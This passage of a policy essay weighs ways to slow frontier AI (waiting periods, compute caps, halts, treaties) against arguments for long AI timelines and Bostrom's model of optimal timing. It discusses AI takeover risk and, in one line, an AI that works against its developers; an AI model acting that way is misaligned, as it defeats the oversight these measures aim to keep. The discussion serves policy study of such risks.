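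The six-week delay in pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the work that leads to more capable AI continues during the six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better training run for January. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

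A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed-up from AI doubles every six months. A model that is 60 days behind then provides about 80% of the newest model's speed-up, so research slows by about a fifth. If the speed-up doubled every 60 days, the older model would provide only half of the newest model's speed-up. A waiting period therefore slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one, which is useful because a fast takeoff is more dangerous.

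Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same takeoff model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he had hoped pacing might provide.

Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout takeoff. The model also assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate and that AIs quickly get better at research taste. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AIs are slower to learn whether a promising test result will be useful in practice. TED-AI arrived in February 2029 in that variant instead of June 2027, a difference of 20 months.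 That is at least four times the delay from a 60- to 90-day wait, so whether these measures provide enough time depends heavily on an assumption nobody has tested well.

Limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable would buy more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping it at 15% of a company's total, with independent auditors checking how companies use their chips. In their example, a company that spends 64% on this research shifts much of that to serving customers and to safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. A 10% chance of a ten-year delay from a treaty would also average one year, but a government could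 pursue both, because the cap would give it time to negotiate.

A cap would gain most of its time while AIs are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, favors gaining time later, when the danger is greater and AIs can help more with safety research. One of its proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow development more as AIs became more capable.

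### What AI company employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down but took no position on using it yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter and that Amodei and Pachocki signed it. An early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The organizers seem to have focused on senior people, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

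Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to the letter's references to security measures and oversight, because he doesn't expect them to contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted some of this criticism but thought the careful wording had made so many signatures possible.

Those who ask for tools also don't have to decide when to use them. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody knows when extra time will be most valuable, so governments need caps they can tighten or loosen. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, but sees more promise in adjusting its speed. He warns that if nobody develops good methods now, policymakers will use flawed ones later.

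### Would rivals catch up?

The usual objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would take the lead. The United States could gain months before that happened, but probably not the several years that Lifland thinks alignment needs. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that American companies were four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn a lot from American models and algorithms. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months.

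Racing ahead may not preserve the American lead, since China could steal the finished models. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes most dangerous.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) emphasizes that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, those chips can do the work of more researchers, so an American project that had slowed down could speed up again quickly. Parrack acknowledges that export controls could fail and that China might combine its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a combined Chinese project.

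### What happens to the unused chips?

Unused chips could make the end of a pause more dangerous. If companies keep building data centers but can't use them to improve AI, they will have far more computing power when the restrictions end. Kokotajlo thinks they could have 10 or even 100 times as much, which would make any renewed race much faster. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress would surge only if the restrictions ended suddenly or someone evaded them, and if developers could quickly make up the lost progress. Governments could avoid the surge by lifting limits gradually, but they might not be able to if a treaty collapsed.

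Plan A proposes destroying the data centers built since the deal if the deal breaks down, which would return both countries to roughly the computing power they started with. It may be hard to persuade investors to pay for buildings designed to be destroyed, and one reader expected markets to react badly to a proposal to put data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese bombs. Limiting chip production would avoid a stockpile of chips altogether.

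### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Delay would also postpone any medical benefits superintelligence could bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) weighs the lives lost to such a delay against the danger of launching superintelligence before it is safe. Kokotajlo has compared even Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he considers the alternatives worse. Bostrom instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it.

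In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, assuming it ends aging. Compared with never launching superintelligence, launching it now increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

When waiting makes superintelligence safer, the best waiting time is

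*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p₀* is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m₀* = 1/40 and *m₁* = 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. With a few combinations of initial risk and safety progress, the formula gives these waits:

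| Initial risk | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, waiting is pointless when safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is fast. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly.

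The formula can also support a delay as long as Plan A's. The AI Futures Project has used a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed as an illustration, and Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A. If ten years of work reduced the risk steadily from 75% to 15%, and a takeover killed everyone, the best wait would be about 11 years. Someone who accepts Bostrom's method can therefore favor Plan A if they agree with Plan A about the danger.

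In Bostrom's model, giving less weight to the distant future usually favors a longer wait, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less time to wait or less to lose.

He also separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months of that pause, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also saves its longest pause for highly capable AI, but it allows about five years because it assumes alignment will take longer.

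A major objection is that the calculation counts only people alive today, while extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts those generations and expects delay to reduce the risk. He leaves that analysis for a later paper and says this one doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

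Waiting also does less harm if weaker AI can provide some of the benefits. In Plan A, AIs at the level of top experts are curing diseases by the mid-2030s, and Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035. Patients would then lose much less from waiting until 2040 for superintelligence. This argument is weaker for Plan S, which would leave doctors with roughly today's AI for decades.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but some of them, such as secret development, are failures of enforcement. The tools the employees asked for in July would make such failures less likely.

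## What would change if superintelligence came in the 2040s?

Superintelligence could arrive in the 2040s because governments held it back, as in Plan A, or because AI progress was slow. If governments held it back, they would already have a treaty and inspectors. If progress was slow, companies would have spent fifteen years or more trying and failing to build superintelligence, while AI steadily improved and the forecast emergency never came. Slow progress is the harder test for plans written with an early date in mind.

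### Why progress might be slow

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work and about a 30% chance of it within ten years. His more recent median for full automation is 2040.

Jobs that people can do from home pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so Erdil reasons that AI that did all of them should bring in about that much. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Getting from there to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, so at one doubling a year AI would take over remote work around 2032. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Erdil expects AI's growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, so reaching $20 trillion would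 take decades instead of eight years.

He also expects AI to need far more chips. By his estimate, the world's human brains perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, some 2,500 times as many as all of Nvidia's data-center chips could at the end of 2024. Erdil points out that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost shrinks as the work gets harder. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. People with short timelines often assume that once AI can do a job, it will do it much faster and more cheaply than a person. If AI workers instead need as much computation as the people they replace, the world will need about 20 years to build enough chips, and annual spending on data centers will have to reach something like $10 trillion.

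An intelligence explosion could bring the date forward if AIs improved AI without needing many more chips. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He expects automated researchers to run short of real-world data and of chips for experiments, though he conceded his arguments on this point were "not very strong".

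Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers could be held up by another bottleneck, the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed the need to learn from real-world use. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures, and customers may not want to use it while it is still making those mistakes.

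### What 2026 did to the argument

The evidence has weakened the argument about experiments most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It has told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

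A doubling is still far from the tenfold jump that Erdil thought unlikely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that much of what the investigators saw had several plausible explanations.

Spending hasn't slowed yet either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these figures imply that spending has roughly doubled each year, which is the path that leads to 2032. But the internet boom lasted ten years before it collapsed, so two years of fast growth can't refute Erdil's view.

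The case for long timelines has held up best on open-ended research, where nobody can quickly check an answer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described an experiment in which his team gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem. Human researchers had already written a paper on the problem but hadn't put it online, so they could judge the results and the agents couldn't look up the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. Measurement problems may partly explain that gap, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research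 are also getting harder to measure.

Arrival in the 2040s looks less likely than it did in 2025, but ruling it out would be rash. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world is 2038, so he puts half of his probability on later years. Even by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, AGI could take decades longer if it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s.

### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a research program on the expectation that AI will take decades to change society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean AI's effects will be small. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

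They divide AI's path into the economy into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organizations restructure around the technology. Adaptation takes the longest. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power, they gained little. It took them 40 years to work out that electricity let them rebuild the whole factory around an assembly line, which also required new hiring and training practices and new labor laws.

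In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which automatically brings the others. A company might automate the search for small improvements and call that self-improvement. A cancer drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Narayanan's team also found that while the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds on the same tasks, but much less useful if it might fail on any of them.

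He also said that, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow fields, AI seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science. Four months later, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can check proofs, so the result fits the view that AI does best on checkable work, but it makes the claim about creativity much harder to defend.

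The program has since moved somewhat closer to its opponents' views. In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organization, STABL, and wrote that they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to test agents regularly for signs of recursive self-improvement. But they still think that human and organizational change will determine the pace, and they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, to be central to policy. In their view, both AI executives and many of the industry's critics focus too much on capabilities and too little on what happens afterward.

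I find this more convincing as a forecast of AI's benefits than of its dangers.

Clinical trials delay a cure, but they wouldn't delay an AI that broke into computer systems or worked against its developers. Someone can accept that offices and hospitals will take decades to adapt and still expect superintelligence in 2030. Narayanan answers that intelligence has limits (no AI will predict the weather a year ahead), that people with AI tools can stay ahead of AI acting alone, and that society should refuse to let AI run companies. Governments would have to adopt and enforce that refusal, so it isn't evidence that the danger is far away.

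The two camps disagree by decades about the date, but they share some recommendations. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, lists transparency from developers, independent audits, a government that can track AI progress, a ban on unmonitored recursive self-improvement, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself.

### The government project, export controls and power

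Nobody in 2027 will know that superintelligence is due in 2045, so each recommendation has to be judged partly by its drawbacks if the early date proved wrong.

Aschenbrenner's government project fails this test. If it began in 2028, officials would have to keep a secret crash program going for seventeen years without reaching its goal, and the companies they had merged into it might no longer be the best. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that a financial crash could wipe out today's leading companies well before 2035. Narayanan rejects the idea of a race, because he doesn't think any single milestone brings the economic rewards. The project could make sense again in the late 2030s if a short takeoff looked close by then.

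Export controls would also fail to preserve a lasting lead. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference that equals only about two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. A two-year lead could decide a race that ends in 2028, and China is still vulnerable to disruption of the chip supply chain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that such disruption would hurt China more than the United States, and that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it will have had 13 years to do so. Ord writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but had shorter timelines in mind. A separate Chinese supply chain would also make any later treaty on chips harder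 to enforce.

The power build-out could be slower. Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 was meant for a race, and in a slow world it would leave some investors with plants that nobody needed yet. The world might still need more electricity eventually. Erdil forecasts that computing capacity will grow 25,000-fold, from 4 × 10²¹ operations a second to 10²⁶, but over 20 years that is only about 66% a year, and more efficient chips would supply much of it. Utilities could then plan transmission lines and nuclear plants on their usual schedules instead of connecting whatever they can build soonest.

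### Laboratory security and embedded evaluators

Laboratories would still need strong security, and they could achieve more of it. A 2045 date leaves time to build the data centers Aschenbrenner wanted, which would be secure against state attackers. Rushing to protect today's algorithmic secrets would matter less, since most will be obsolete by 2040. But companies would need good security in the meantime, because a stolen model that is expert at hacking is dangerous whether or not superintelligence is near.

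Embedded evaluators would still make sense too, but they would need firmer legal rights. In METR's investigation, Anthropic let the investigators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. That arrangement is reasonable for an evaluation set up within months. Over fifteen years, legislators could let a regulator see the full evidence, and evaluators could become a licensed profession with published standards, as accountants did. Narayanan already sees evaluation separating from the work of building AI, and suggests that perhaps half of the papers at a major conference should be about evaluation.

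### What happens to a compute cap by 2040?

Aguirre's cap on training is 10²⁷ operations. If a dangerous ability needed exactly that much in 2025, and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in 2040 it would need

*10²⁷ / 3¹⁵ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ operations*

Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring, could do that in a little over an hour, so the cap would still be law but would no longer stop anyone.

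The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho's newer best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in 2040 | Falls below MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2042 |
| 2-fold | 3 × 10²² | 2035 |
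| 3-fold | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2031 |
| 10-fold | 10¹² | 2028 |
| 50-fold | About 30 | 2027 |

A phone can do 10¹² operations in a second, and a page of a child's arithmetic homework takes thirty. Neither amount of computation could train a dangerous AI, so rates that high can't last until 2040.

There are good reasons to expect the trend to break. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the newer model should be a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including data that larger models produce. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, for about 3% of the computation, but the larger model had to be trained first. A cap that stopped people from training large models would cut off that source of progress.

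Many improvements also work only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small training experiments and surveyed other research. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but they could account for less than 100-fold at small scales, or about 1.5-fold a year. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, explains much of the difference. Ho cites their finding that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny training run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to be only a small drag on an intelligence explosion. But scale dependence may matter more for a cap, which fails when small training runs catch up, than for an explosion, which would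 happen in the largest data centers.

The data behind all these rates are poor. Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and a critic argued that the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers could be as much as nine times too high. The rates could also be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computation developers need to repeat what others have already achieved falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

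A late arrival would be evidence that algorithms had improved slowly. If they had improved tenfold every year until 2040, superintelligence would almost certainly have come much sooner. If slow progress explains the delay, the top rows of the table are more likely, and a cap would last longer than if a treaty were holding back technology that was otherwise ready.

Even at twofold a year, though, a fixed cap wouldn't last fifteen years. An agency would have to lower it regularly, and inspectors would have to watch more and more hardware. That works down to about 10²² operations, which 16 chips would still need a week to perform. At a cap of 7 × 10¹⁹, inspectors would have to watch ordinary offices, and regulators would need some other way to recognize dangerous AI.

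### A halt and automated alignment research

An immediate halt could fail if superintelligence is due in 2045, because an agreement that began in 2027 and lasted Bourgon's 10 or 20 years might collapse before the dangerous period. MIRI's case for preparing a halt doesn't depend on the date, though. Maintaining an off switch would let governments wait to halt development until they need to. This works only if they can tell when a halt is needed, and MIRI's main reason for stopping early is that they might not be able to.

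People would do more of the alignment research, with AI assisting them. On a short timeline, automating this research is almost the only way to fit decades of work into the time left, which is why OpenAI built its plans around it. By 2045, people could do much of the work themselves. They would probably also have to, because the most likely reason for superintelligence arriving late is that AI stayed bad at open-ended research, and much alignment research is open-ended. AI could still run experiments, write code and check proofs for human researchers throughout those years.

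### What more time would allow

Treaties with inspections would become realistic. If governments started in 2027 and took as long as they did with nuclear weapons, they would have a treaty in 2038 and full inspections in 2044. That timetable is a reason to start soon even if superintelligence doesn't come until the 2040s.

A theory of alignment is possible too, though far from certain. Miotti's 20-year period for developing a science of controllable AI would end in 2047. New fields can grow quickly. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A student who begins a doctorate in alignment in 2027 could be running a laboratory by 2040.

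Human cognitive enhancement is the most speculative option. Yudkowsky, who doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years, has put some hope in making people more intelligent. He doubts there is time for genetic engineering, and on a short timeline he is clearly right, since a child born in 2030 would be only 15 even in 2045. Drugs or brain implants for adults could help sooner, if anyone developed them.

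More broadly, Ord recommends relying less on the details of today's world. In 2040, a friendship with the current president may be useless, and so may a law that names today's companies or assumes today's training methods.

### "Long" timelines are short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the 2040s are no reason to relax. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might come in 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparing was a waste of time. In 2016 one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025 most forecasts, including those of well-known skeptics, fell between three and 20 years, and Erdil's 2045 would once have counted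 as a short timeline.

A commenter on the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* replied that timelines had shortened only among people in technology, and that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI would soon replace them, with one saying "not in our lifetimes". That was early in 2025, and fewer of them would probably laugh now. Toner's point also depends only on the views of people who have studied the question and still expect a long wait. If they are right, governments have about as much time as it took to set up the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, with little left over.

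The table ranks the recommendations by how much their value depends on the date.

| Recommendation | If superintelligence comes in the 2040s | Sensitivity to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Government AGI project | Fails: a crash program can't last that long | High |
| Export controls | Fail: China has time to build its own chips | High |
| Immediate halt | Fails: it uses up the agreement too early | High |
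| 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 | Changes form: ordinary grid planning | High |
| Automated alignment research | Changes form: AI assists human researchers | Medium |
| Compute cap | Changes form: an agency keeps lowering it | Medium |
| Treaty with inspection | Stands: there is time to build it properly | Medium |
| Embedded evaluators | Stand: they become a profession with legal rights | Low |
| Laboratory security | Stands: stronger protection becomes possible | Low |
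| Off switch | Stands: governments keep it ready | Low |
| Transparency and independent audits | Stand: useful at any level of AI | Low |
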